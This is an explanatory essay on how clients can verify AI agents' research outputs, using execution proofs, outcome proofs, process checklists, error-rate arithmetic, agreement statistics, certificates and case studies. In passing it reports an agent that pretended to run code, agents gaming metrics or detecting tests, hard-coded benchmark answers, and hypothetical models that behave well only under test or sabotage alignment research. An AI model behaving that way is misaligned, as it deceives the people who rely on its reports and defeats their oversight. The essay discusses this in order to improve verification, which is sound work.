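# Verifying Open-Ended AI Agent Outputs: Outcome Proofs and Human, AI or Validator Review

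## What it takes to verify an agent's work

An AI agent is a language model running inside software that lets it take actions such as searching the web, opening files, running code and calling other programs. It sometimes works for hours before handing over a research report, a proof, a data analysis or a change to a program. Somebody then has to decide whether to accept that output, and verification means getting good grounds for the decision. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) call an agent's success verifiable when evidence outside the model's own narrative can confirm it, so the agent's own report that it has finished the job and double-checked the figures does not count.

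John D. Cook (2025) notes in *Automation and Validation* that an AI that gets 90% of its work right could be very valuable if its user can identify the wrong 10%. Otherwise, the user must either recheck everything or accept the errors. Errors are hardest to identify in open-ended outputs, which can take many acceptable forms and have no reference answer to compare them with.

### Three questions about one report

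Suppose a client hires an agent to compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses over the next five years, with special attention to long-term growth. Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, gave this task to two agents, one running an OpenAI model and one an Anthropic model. Suppose the client also sets a written criterion for accepting the report: it must concentrate on growth, and every figure in it must appear in the source cited for it. The client can then ask three separate questions about the finished work: whether the agent ran as claimed, whether the report meets the written criterion, and whether the report is what the client needed.

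An execution proof is evidence that the agent ran as claimed, meaning that the promised model did the work on the stated inputs and the agent made the searches it lists. It may be a cryptographic proof of the model's computation or a signed log of the agent's actions. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, design a log that lets an auditor confirm that each step was authorised and that nobody altered the record afterwards. Their guarantees cover the steps the agent took, not the quality of the final document. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, points out that a model can correctly compute a false answer and state it confidently, and the proof of its computation will still be valid. If the agent invents a revenue figure for Alphabet, for example, an execution proof can show that the promised model produced the figure but not that the figure is correct.

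An outcome proof is evidence that a result meets the written criterion, and anyone can check it by a fixed procedure without trusting the agent. A mathematical theorem has a complete outcome proof when a computer confirms every line of the argument. The client's report can have only a partial one, because a program can fetch each cited page, look for the figure and redo the arithmetic, but no fixed procedure can determine whether a report "concentrates on growth". Sharma and Suchdev had to read the reports and label them by judgement.

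Work that meets the criterion may still not be what the client needs. While working for Amazon's drone programme, Cook looked into formally verified collision-avoidance software and found that its guarantee held only for two objects moving at exactly constant velocity and the same altitude. The proof was sound, but it did not cover the way real aircraft fly.

The two research agents show the same gap in ordinary prose. Sharma and Suchdev requested 24 reports with a stated priority of either growth or resilience, and 21 addressed that priority. Six of the growth reports named a company with stronger growth prospects. In four of them, the OpenAI agent weighed growth against risk or predictability and chose Microsoft, while in the other two, the Anthropic agent went by the pace of growth and chose Alphabet. Neither agent asked what the client meant by growth. Both readings are reasonable, and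 the text of a report can't show which one the client would have wanted. The study is small, with 36 runs of one task on a single day, but a larger study would not make it easier to tell the client's preference from a report.

So the client's need usually calls for review, in which a person, an AI model or a group judges whether to accept the work. That judgement has to draw on knowledge of the client, a requirement that is easy to underestimate. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes literature reports for individual researchers. It beat rival systems on most of the measures that AI judges scored. In interviews, 21 users were satisfied with 73% of what the agent produced, but they pointed out nine kinds of flaw that those measures had missed, including profiles that overstated a user's expertise. AI judges asked to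 predict the users' ratings never did better than always guessing the most common rating.

The answer to one of these questions doesn't determine the answers to the others. For example, if a human secretly wrote a report, the claim about how the agent ran would be false, but the client might still be completely satisfied with the report.

### Output, outcome and process

The criterion and the client's need both concern the output, the document as it stands on delivery. The client could instead wait for the outcome, meaning what later happens in the world: whether Alphabet really outgrew Microsoft, or whether an investment paid off. Outcomes can settle points that no reader of the report could settle. But here they take five years to arrive, and luck muddies them, since a careful forecast can fail and a careless one come true. (Usage varies. Writers on agent evaluation often say "outcome"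 for the final answer itself, and an outcome proof likewise concerns the delivered result, not its later consequences.)

The client could instead examine the process by which the agent arrived at its text, including its searches, readings, calculations and inferences. In AI, the usual source for the distinction between process and outcome is *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 essay by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought, who credit the ideas mainly to Paul Christiano and Jon Uesato. The essay cites the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan well, not because they had seen a series of similar telescopes succeed. It also describes a literature review on whether to take iron supplements. A reader who doesn't know the answer can still check that the reviewer fixed the question,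 searched for studies, checked whether each was a randomised trial on a comparable population, and excluded those that weren't.

Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons for judging process rather than outcomes. First, outcome data is expensive or impossible to collect for long-range forecasts, policy decisions and theoretical research. Second, a system optimised for a measure of results will eventually find ways to raise its score without doing the work. They were writing about training AI systems, but both reasons also apply to accepting work from them. They concede that a system optimised end to end for a single metric will almost always do better on that metric.

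Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) turn the idea into a procedure in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, a position paper at the computational linguistics conference EACL. They borrow it from public health, where researchers have long studied how an intervention was carried out as well as whether the trial succeeded. For each task, a person writes a checklist of yes-or-no questions about the steps the agent should take. An AI judge reads the complete record of the run and answers them. The compliance score is the share of yes answers, and it can give more weight to riskier steps.

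In one of their tasks, an agent must work out how many points the Formula 1 drivers older than 28 scored at a race, which it must first identify from a remark by Kimi Räikkönen. An agent running GPT-4.1 got the right total and a weighted compliance score of 84 out of 100. It lost marks for adding up the points itself instead of running code, as the checklist required. An agent running the smaller GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 but got the answer wrong because of a reasoning error late in the task. A third, running o3-mini, scored 25. It never looked up the race calendar, settled on the wrong race and pretended to run code. Grading only the answers would give the last two agents the same mark, even though the GPT-4.1-mini agent worked methodically.

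That study covers only 20 tasks and mainly shows that the method is workable. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. In 68% of the records analysed, the agent gathered a piece of evidence and didn't use it, and in only 26% did it revise a belief after a result refuted it. A mark for the final answer cannot detect either habit, however common it is. The percentages may not describe current agents, because the models date from 2024 and 2025 and a language model did the labelling.

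Judging the process requires the full record of the run, which a client who buys a finished report may never see. It also requires experts to write and maintain checklists, and a checklist that is too rigid penalises a sound approach its author did not foresee. An agent can also follow nearly every step and still be wrong, as GPT-4.1-mini did, so a process check works best alongside a check of the output.

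### False accepts, false rejects and the base rate

Any check can pass a bad output (a false accept) or fail a good one (a false reject). How likely a passing output is to be good depends on the rates of both errors and on the base rate, the share of all checked outputs that are good.

Write p for the base rate, s for the chance that the check accepts a good output, and f for the chance that it accepts a bad one. Good outputs that pass make up a share ps of all outputs, and bad outputs that pass make up a share (1 − p)f. The chance that an accepted output is good is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

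P(good | accepted) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a reviewer with s = 0.9 and f = 0.3 checks 100 reports, of which 60 are good. The reviewer accepts 54 of the good reports and 12 of the 40 bad ones, so 82% of the accepted reports are good. If the same reviewer checks 100 reports from a weaker agent, of which only 10 are good, the reviewer accepts 9 good reports and 27 bad ones, so only 25% of the accepted reports are good.

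The same relation is easier to use in terms of odds. The odds that an accepted output is good equal the odds before the check multiplied by s/f, which is 3 for this reviewer. If the base rate is 10% and the client wants 90% of accepted reports to be good, the odds must rise from 1:9 to 9:1, so s/f must be 81. With s at 0.9, the reviewer can accept only about one in 90 bad reports.

Real checks span a wide range. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on such errors, cites an AI verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a mathematics test and rejected 16.2% of right ones, which is close to the invented reviewer above. Another model in the same synthesis accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. At a base rate of 10%, the formula gives 22% for the lenient verifier and 77% for the strict one. (The two figures come from different test sets,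 so they illustrate the arithmetic and do not rank the models.)

The formula depends only on the ratio s/f, so a check that rejects nearly everything can look excellent even though it rejects most good work. For *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 language models wrote programs to check the work of agents. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of bad solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. A client who relied on the programs with the lowest acceptance rate for valid work would discard almost four in five good solutions.

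When bad items are rare, a check that flags few good items can still be wrong most of the time it flags something. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools that look for fabricated citations in research papers, and took 2% as a realistic share of fabrications. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 47.6% of fabricated citations and 5.0% of genuine ones. At a 2% share, 10,000 citations would include 200 fabrications, and the model would flag about 95 of them along with 490 of the 9,800 genuine citations. Only 16% of its flags would be right, which was the best result among the tools developed independently of the benchmark.

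The formula also treats s and f as fixed, but both can change. Kim and colleagues found that changing the wording of the prompt moved a model's rate of false flags by 10 to 37 percentage points. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 41.1% to 75.9% on papers too recent to be in its training data. A better agent raises the base rate, but its remaining errors may be harder to see, which would raise f.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

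Measuring s and f takes a set of outputs whose quality somebody already knows. For open-ended work such a set is often missing, and researchers report inter-rater agreement in its place: how often reviewers of the same output reach the same verdict. The plain percentage, or raw agreement, can mislead, because two reviewers who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads a word. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two reviewers, corrects for this:

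κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which two reviewers would agree if each accepted the same share of reports as before but chose them at random. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is equal to chance, and negative when it is worse than chance. The table shows two invented cases, each with 100 reports and two reviewers, A and B.

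| Case | Both accept | Only A accepts | Only B accepts | Both reject | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each accepts 90 | 82 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 84% | 82% | 0.11 |
| Each accepts 50 | 42 | 8 | 8 | 42 | 84% | 50% | 0.68 |

In the upper row, the reviewers would agree on 82% of the reports by chance alone, both accepting 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both rejecting 1%, so the observed 84% is barely an improvement. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar pattern among three language models that labelled the same answers under identical prompts. In one category the models agreed at a high rate, but kappa was low because nearly all the labels were the same. Kappa averaged 0.118 across categories, below the 0.60 that is a common minimum for strong agreement. Because kappa depends this much on the mix of verdicts, values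 from studies with different mixes are hard to compare.

Perfect agreement between reviewers (a kappa of 1) would not show that they are right. Two reviewers who both accept any report with a long list of references will pass the same fabrications. Adding reviewers helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on using AI agents for economic theory, describes the problem of shared mistakes in mathematical work, where an error goes undetected if the agent that proposes a result and the agent that checks it share a flawed lemma.

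Low agreement between reviewers is also ambiguous. If one reviewer takes "growth" to mean speed and another takes it to mean steadiness, they will disagree about the report on Microsoft and Alphabet even if both read it correctly. Replacing the reviewers would not fix this, because the problem is in the criterion.

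## Why research and reasoning resist automatic checking

A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but a program can check the finished grid instantly by confirming that every row, column and box contains each digit once. Most research has no such simple check. There are different kinds of obstacles, and several can apply to a single report.

### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), AI researcher Jason Wei uses "asymmetry of verification" to mean the difference between the effort of solving a problem and the effort of checking the solution. Wei also gives cases in which this difference vanishes or reverses. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits the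 general population would take years.

According to Wei's "verifier's law", the ease of training an AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely, so progress depends on scoring attempts quickly and accurately. The table applies Wei's five conditions for verifiability to a sudoku and three kinds of research work.

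| Condition | Sudoku | Essay | Literature review | Claim that a diet improves health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Rarely | On accuracy, less so on emphasis | Yes, given an agreed measure of health |
| A check takes seconds | Yes | No | Only for whether the cited studies exist | No, it takes years |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Only if programs or AI models do the checking | Only if programs or AI models do the checking | Only with many trials |
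| The result of the check tracks quality closely | Yes | Weakly | In part | Yes, if the trial is large and randomised |
| The check can rank solutions | No, a grid is right or wrong | Yes, but readers rank differently | Yes, but readers rank differently | Yes, by size of effect |

Only some parts of the literature review meet the conditions. A program can confirm that each cited study exists, but somebody has to read the study to know whether it supports the sentence that cites it. To learn whether the review leaves out an important study, a checker would have to repeat the search, because the text doesn't show what is missing. Scientific claims vary just as much in how hard they are to check. A reader may be able to rerun a simulation overnight, while testing the diet takes a trial with thousands of people.

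Wei supports the law by observing that most benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, as Wei also notes, a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-check tests to compare with. Nobody has measured "verifiability" on a scale either, so the word "proportional" is best read loosely.

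The law also does not imply that AI will be bad at work nobody can check. Models learn to write essays and reviews largely by imitating human text, which requires no checker. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun et al., 2026), a survey of developments up to June 2026, describes one system that produced 100 papers in 228 hours and another that wrote papers for about $15 each. The survey found that models were much less reliable at judging whether such papers were correct or new. This is awkward for clients, because the supply of plausible work grows faster than the means of telling good work from bad.

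Some of Wei's easy cases are also harder than they look. Wei writes that any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works. A layperson can see that the photos load but can't tell whether the site leaks passwords. Confirming that a program never fails is harder than confirming that it works in a few tries. At the extreme, Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop.

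A client can get around Turing's result by refusing any program that does not come with a proof that it stops. The producer, rather than the client, then has to make the work easy to check, as outcome proofs also require. This only helps where such a proof is possible, which is not the case for most claims in a research report.

### No answer key, and no cheap way to make one

Preparation can make checking easier. Wei gives the example of a competition mathematics problem, where a marker with the answer key can grade any final answer at a glance. The essay *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes such problems, which can be checked only because someone already has the answers, from problems that can be checked without them, such as a coding task that comes with tests. Benchmarks often rely on stored answers, but a client with a real research question has none, because the client is paying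 the agent to find the answer.

Sergey Gusev and David Bernal Neira ran into the problem on a large scale in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). They gave groups of coding agents a topic or a whole field, access to the literature and computing tools, and an instruction to make correct and useful progress without stopping. They supplied no scientific ideas, and a fresh agent reviewed every result. Within weeks the agents had produced research notes, paper-length drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science.

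The two researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked, and a computer verified several of the proofs step by step. But they estimate that a full review would take them months, and they don't know how much of the rest is correct or new. The rest may be less reliable, because people often start with the results that are easiest to check.

Without an answer key, a client can have a second person or agent do the task independently and compare the results. That takes about as much work as the original task, and if both make the same mistake, their results will still agree. Reading the first agent's work closely may be no faster. Wei remarks that following someone else's data-processing code and confirming that it works can take as long as writing it. If checking takes a client as much work as doing the task, delegation saves nothing, even if the agent charges nothing.

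When a machine does the checking, producing a result and verifying it can take very different amounts of time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had taken 88 hours to prove that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when a smooth external force drives the fluid. Translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and running the check took another 17 hours, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira. Mathematicians were still working through the 166-page report later that month, partly to confirm that the statement in Lean matched the mathematical claim.

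### Criteria that nobody can write in full

Even a client with unlimited time to check needs to know what to check for. Economists have studied a version of this problem in incomplete contracts, which leave out something that later matters, either because the parties did not foresee it or because they could not describe it in terms a court could enforce. *What Info Is Verifiable?*, an essay on economics and law, gives the example that people can insure themselves against rain, because a court can establish whether it rained, but not against feeling discouraged.

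Oliver Hart and John Moore formalized the idea in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988). In their model, a buyer and a seller sign a contract before they know the product's value or production cost. They learn both later and can then renegotiate, but they cannot prove either to a court. Because each side expects to share the gains from its own preparations with the other, both tend to prepare too little.

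A client who commissions a literature review can require fifty sources in the contract, but can't define in enforceable terms what it means to weigh conflicting trials sensibly. If payment depends only on the number of sources, the agent has no reason to weigh the trials.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied the theory to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), comparing the reward that a designer gives an AI system to an incomplete contract. In one example, a robot earns its reward for carrying boxes across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The reward doesn't mention the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker's contract wouldn't mention the vase either, but the worker would walk around it because shared norms fill the gaps in the contract. Shi and Joo (2025), in *Operator*, observe that this work left open how to make an AI system's sensitivity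 to norms usable in practice. Their own scheme, in which participants stake money on whether a result is correct, accepts only tasks whose errors someone can expose at a manageable cost.

In research, the criteria for a good answer often change during the work. Suppose a client asks whether working from home lowers productivity, and the agent finds that some studies measure productivity by calls handled, others by lines of code, and others by supervisors' ratings. A good report might explain that the question has no single answer and propose three narrower questions. Under a checklist written for the original question, that report would lose marks, while one that averaged the incompatible figures could pass.

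Hart and Moore assume that buyer and seller can both see a product's quality, even if a court cannot, but often the buyer can't see it either. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), by Michael Darby and Edi Karni, introduced the term credence goods for products whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after purchase. A shopper can judge the colour of a coat before buying it and the taste of tinned fish after eating it. But a patient whose surgeon removes an appendix feels the same afterwards whether the appendix was diseased or healthy.

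Much research is a credence good, meaning that buyers often can't judge its quality even after using it. A company that drops a product because an agent's report predicted weak demand will never learn whether the product would have sold. The usual worry with surgeons and car mechanics is that they know the truth and profit from hiding it, and one remedy is to get the diagnosis from someone who doesn't sell the repair. An independent reviewer can provide a similar check on an agent's report. Incentives for honesty help less with agents, because an agent can be wrong without any sign that it has detected its own error.

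### Novelty and importance

A finding can be accurate but worth little, because someone else made it first or because nothing follows from it. In September 2026, a biological discovery raised both doubts. Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that agents running its Claude model had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system in the DNA of bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria.

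*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search in which Anthropic's scientists gave Claude one brief, to find new systems involving reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA) in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. One agent planned and ran each task, and a second reviewed it. After 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions without human input, the agents had filed 19 reports for people to read. The discovery began as a side path, when an agent reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme noted that a repeating pattern was visible "by eye". Before filing its report, the agent counted the repeats and searched known systems and published research for anything similar. The layout resembles that of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have turned into a gene-editing tool.

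Parts of this were straightforward to check. Anyone with the DNA sequence can count the repeats, which number between 3 and 21. In the laboratory, Anthropic's scientists found that the repeats produce distinct short RNA molecules. In published data from one phage, these made up as much as 8% of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. But the team had not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs, and in late October Anthropic still described the system's function as unknown.

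Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, soon challenged the claim to novelty, saying that his own unpublished work described the same pattern. "It is essentially the same finding," he told CNN (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) adds that Mestre had used Claude heavily during his doctorate and had stored unpublished work on these systems, including dissertation drafts, in a private account. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, but thought it more likely that prior knowledge and human direction had contributed more to the search than the company's wording implied.

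No automatic check could have settled whether the finding was new, because a single dissertation draft can disprove a claim of novelty, and a search of the published literature cannot rule out that one exists. Outsiders cannot yet compare Mestre's unpublished work with Anthropic's. The claim that the work was done "autonomously" is also hard to check. An execution proof could show that nobody intervened during the 21.5 hours, but not how much human expertise shaped the brief beforehand. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, whom Recul quotes, pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

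The importance of the finding is even harder to judge at this stage. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the work "genuinely intriguing", which is a reason to continue it but not evidence of what it will lead to. Researchers first noticed CRISPR as an odd repeat in the DNA of certain bacteria, and a reviewer at the time would have had no basis for predicting gene-editing medicines.

Truth and value are easier to separate in mathematics, because a computer can settle completely whether a theorem is true. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published three days after OpenAI's Navier-Stokes announcement, contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The signatories accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but argue that solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution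 to a famous problem reliably signalled new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. The signatories fear that if companies rush to mass-produce solutions, the answers will arrive without the ideas or the people to develop them.

Not every mathematician shares this ranking of aims. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems, and he does not want to call either temperament wrong. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He argues that mathematicians have always used theorems they had not fully understood, so machine-made proofs add to their tools. In the second response, M.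 Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters more than results but notes that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for producing papers.

The dispute matters for verification because experts who all accept a proof can still disagree about its value. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations" as well as for proofs. That would reward something closer to understanding, but people would have to judge the explanations, since whether an explanation enlightens depends on the reader.

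### Late outcomes and lucky conclusions

Waiting for events to settle the matter can be slow and expensive. Suppose an agent claims that a diet lowers the five-year risk of a heart attack from 5% to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly this many people in each of two groups:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.05 − 0.04)² ≈ 6,700

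So checking the claim about the diet takes more than 13,000 people and five years. The researchers must also assign the diet at random, because people who choose a healthy diet may also smoke less and exercise more, and a simple comparison could not separate the effects of the diet from those of the other habits. Many claims in business and policy cannot be tested this way. If a government follows an agent's advice on interest rates and inflation falls, the cause may be a drop in oil prices over the same months, and no one can observe what would have happened if the government had ignored the advice.

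Even when the correct answer becomes known, checking against it can miss bad reasoning. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, but the same method wrongly turns 13/34 into 1/4. A marker who checks only the first answer will accept a method that fails on most other fractions.

Lucky guesses are common with yes-or-no questions. Suppose 100 reports each answer one. In 40 of them the agent reasoned soundly and reached the right answer, and in the other 60 it guessed and was right half the time. A check of the conclusions alone would accept 70 reports, and 30 of those, or 43%, would rest on guesses. This does little harm if the client needs only the answer, but it matters a great deal if they plan to apply the argument to a new case or defend it to others.

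A program can check every step of an argument written in a formal language. Research arguments seldom take that form, because they depend on judgements such as whether the patients in a trial resemble the patients a doctor wants to treat. Running code is also a limited check. Kong and colleagues warn that generated code can run without errors while implementing a different algorithm from the one its author describes.

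### Alignment research as a hard case

Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, faces most of these obstacles. Suppose an agent delivers a training method meant to stop future models from deceiving their operators. Researchers can try it on current models, but a more capable model might fail in ways that current ones don't, or might behave well only when it detects that it is being tested. The decisive evidence would come after people had started to rely on that model, when a failure could do serious harm.

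In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes kinds of research by how people can evaluate them. In some work, researchers try to raise a number, such as a benchmark score. In ordinary empirical science, they run experiments and argue about how to interpret the results, but they have a long tradition of settling such arguments. Conceptual work, such as judging whether the overall case for a system's safety is sound, has no score or decisive experiment, and experts often disagree about which contributions are good.

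Carlsmith expects conceptual work to be the hardest to evaluate. He is more hopeful about empirical alignment research, and thinks automating it could produce better tools for checking the rest. He also considers the possibility that the agents doing the research have their own aims and sabotage it. A reviewer would then have to look for deliberately hidden faults as well as honest mistakes.

Researchers have given parts of the problem measurable goals. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They let a small model stand in for the human supervisor and had it label the training data for a larger one. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

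performance gap recovered = (score with weak labels − supervisor's score) / (score with correct labels − supervisor's score)

A value of 0 means the larger model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct labels. GPT-4 performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks when its supervisor was a GPT-2-level model and the training also reinforced GPT-4's own confident predictions.

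Agents can work on raising a number like this without a person judging every attempt, because a program can compute it from labels the researchers already have. But someone has to judge whether a small model is a fair stand-in for a human supervisor. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may learn to imitate human errors more easily than the larger model imitated the small one's, which would make the measured results too optimistic. A measurable goal therefore replaces many separate judgements with one judgement about the measure. This can save a lot of work, but a mistake in the measure affects every result that agents optimise for it.

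## When an outcome can be proved: certificates and formal proofs

A measure can safely replace judgement if only good work scores well on it. Some results in mathematics and computing come close to this, because they arrive with evidence that anyone can check by a fixed procedure. Such an outcome proof gives a client enough reason to accept a result when five conditions hold:

- Somebody fixed the criterion before the work began, so the agent could not choose one to fit its result.
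- A result that meets the criterion is what the client wants.
- Someone other than the agent can observe the evidence.
- Checking the evidence costs far less than producing the result.
- Bad work cannot meet the criterion, whether by luck, error or cheating.

A proof can be free of errors and tricks and still fail the client because it proves a theorem the client did not request. A program can also fail the client by detecting its tests and passing them that way, even if the tests check for the right behaviour. When a check rejects all work that fails its criterion, the false-accept rate f is zero, so every accepted result meets the criterion, however low the base rate of correct work.

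### Certificates

A certificate is extra information that lets anyone confirm an answer with far less effort than it took to find. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not a prime number by giving two factors:

2⁶⁷ − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

Cole reportedly spent his Sundays for three years on the search, but a patient person can do the multiplication by hand in an hour. A wrong pair of numbers would give a different product, so nobody needs to trust Cole or know how he found the right pair.

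A client who wants the prime factors needs more, because either number might split further. Prime numbers have certificates too, as Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975. To certify that 97 is prime, one can supply the number 5 and the prime factors of 96, which are 2 and 3. The checker raises 5 to the powers 96, 48 (96/2) and 32 (96/3), keeping only the remainder after division by 97:

5⁹⁶ → 1, 5⁴⁸ → 96, 5³² → 35

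Only the full power, 5^96, leaves a remainder of 1, so the powers of 5 run through 96 different remainders before they repeat. None of these shares a factor with 97. If 97 were composite, fewer than 96 remainders would share no factor with it, so 97 is prime. Trying every possible divisor is quicker for a number this small, but a certificate (with further certificates for the factors it uses) also works for primes with hundreds of digits, where trying divisors would take far too long.

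AI systems have recently found mathematical objects that are just as easy to check. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists several, including a Hadamard matrix with 668 rows that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and two colleagues found with Claude's help and announced in August 2026. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. A computer can check this one in seconds by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

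A month earlier, Alpöge had used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when a map built from polynomials can be reversed. Others confirmed it by computer within a day. This certificate proves that the conjecture fails in three variables, but Liu notes that experts care mostly about the case with two, which is still open.

An agent can prove that an object exists by producing it, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) raises this problem with earlier benchmarks built on checkable objects. One of these, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, estimates that 10–40% of its problems have no solution of the required form. It also removed two problems in July 2026 because the checking programs could not reliably recognise correct solutions. Another benchmark, *HorizonMath*, checks whether a formula's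 value matches a reference number to many decimal places. An agent could pass this check by writing the number into the formula, so the benchmark also uses an AI judge to reject such answers.

### A certificate for a historical claim

A computation can sometimes settle a question about the past. ECDSA, a widely used standard for digital signatures, relies on curves with equations of the form

y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p)

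where p is a prime and all arithmetic uses remainders after division by p. The US standards agency NIST adopted its curves in 2000. Each b comes from a published 160-bit number, the seed, by way of a hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can choose a b and work back to a seed.

According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation. The agency could have tried seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness that only it knew about. Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that there was some reason for suspicion, because the NSA had put a backdoor into another standard, one for generating random numbers.

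Jerry Solinas of the NSA recalled hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but not the exact words. In October 2023 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty for anyone who could reproduce the seeds. A team at Anthropic claimed it three years later, and Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, sets out the procedure they found, which involves no joke:

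1. Start drand48, a standard random number generator, from a clock time counted in seconds since 1970.
2. Read its output 20 bytes at a time, and treat each group of 20 as a candidate seed.
3. Derive a curve from each candidate, and reject the candidate if the curve fails certain tests.

For the curve P-256, the starting value corresponds to 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the 1,842nd candidate is the published seed. Valsorda wrote a separate program that follows the procedure and obtained the seeds of all five NIST curves of this type.

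Coincidence can't explain the match. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so even with 10,000 candidates for each starting time, the procedure yields fewer than 2⁴⁰ seeds. There are 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds, so the chance that one of these matches an unrelated seed is below one in 2¹²⁰, or roughly one in 10³⁶.

*What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) describes how Claude found the generator. Claude tested whether the seeds looked like the output of common 1990s software. In some related seeds, the first bit of every 32-bit block was zero, which would happen by chance only once in 5,810 cases. The check on the generator would be just as convincing if Claude had found it by a lucky guess.

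The published seeds had fixed the criterion 26 years earlier, anyone can rerun the procedure in minutes, and a false account of the numbers would not reproduce them. Cook concludes that Solinas generated the seeds in good faith, but the computation can't show who ran the program, why they ran it, or whether the starting values came from a clock. Someone could have tried many times of day and kept one that produced a convenient curve.

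Valsorda puts a limit on that possibility. Someone free to choose any second in 1997 or 1998 (about 2²⁶) and any of the first 16 usable candidates for each (2⁴) would have about 2³⁰ options. The best-known proposal for a deliberate backdoor, by Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange, needs 2⁷⁰. The finding therefore rules out their method, but not a flaw that affects at least one curve in a billion. Cryptographers would also have had to miss such a flaw for 25 years.

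Part of the procedure is still unexplained. About half of the seeds that pass all the known tests never appeared in a standard. For P-256, the 876th candidate would also have worked, and nobody knows why the NSA skipped it. Valsorda suspects a bug or a quirk in the original program, but has not found an explanation that fits.

### The parts of a formal proof

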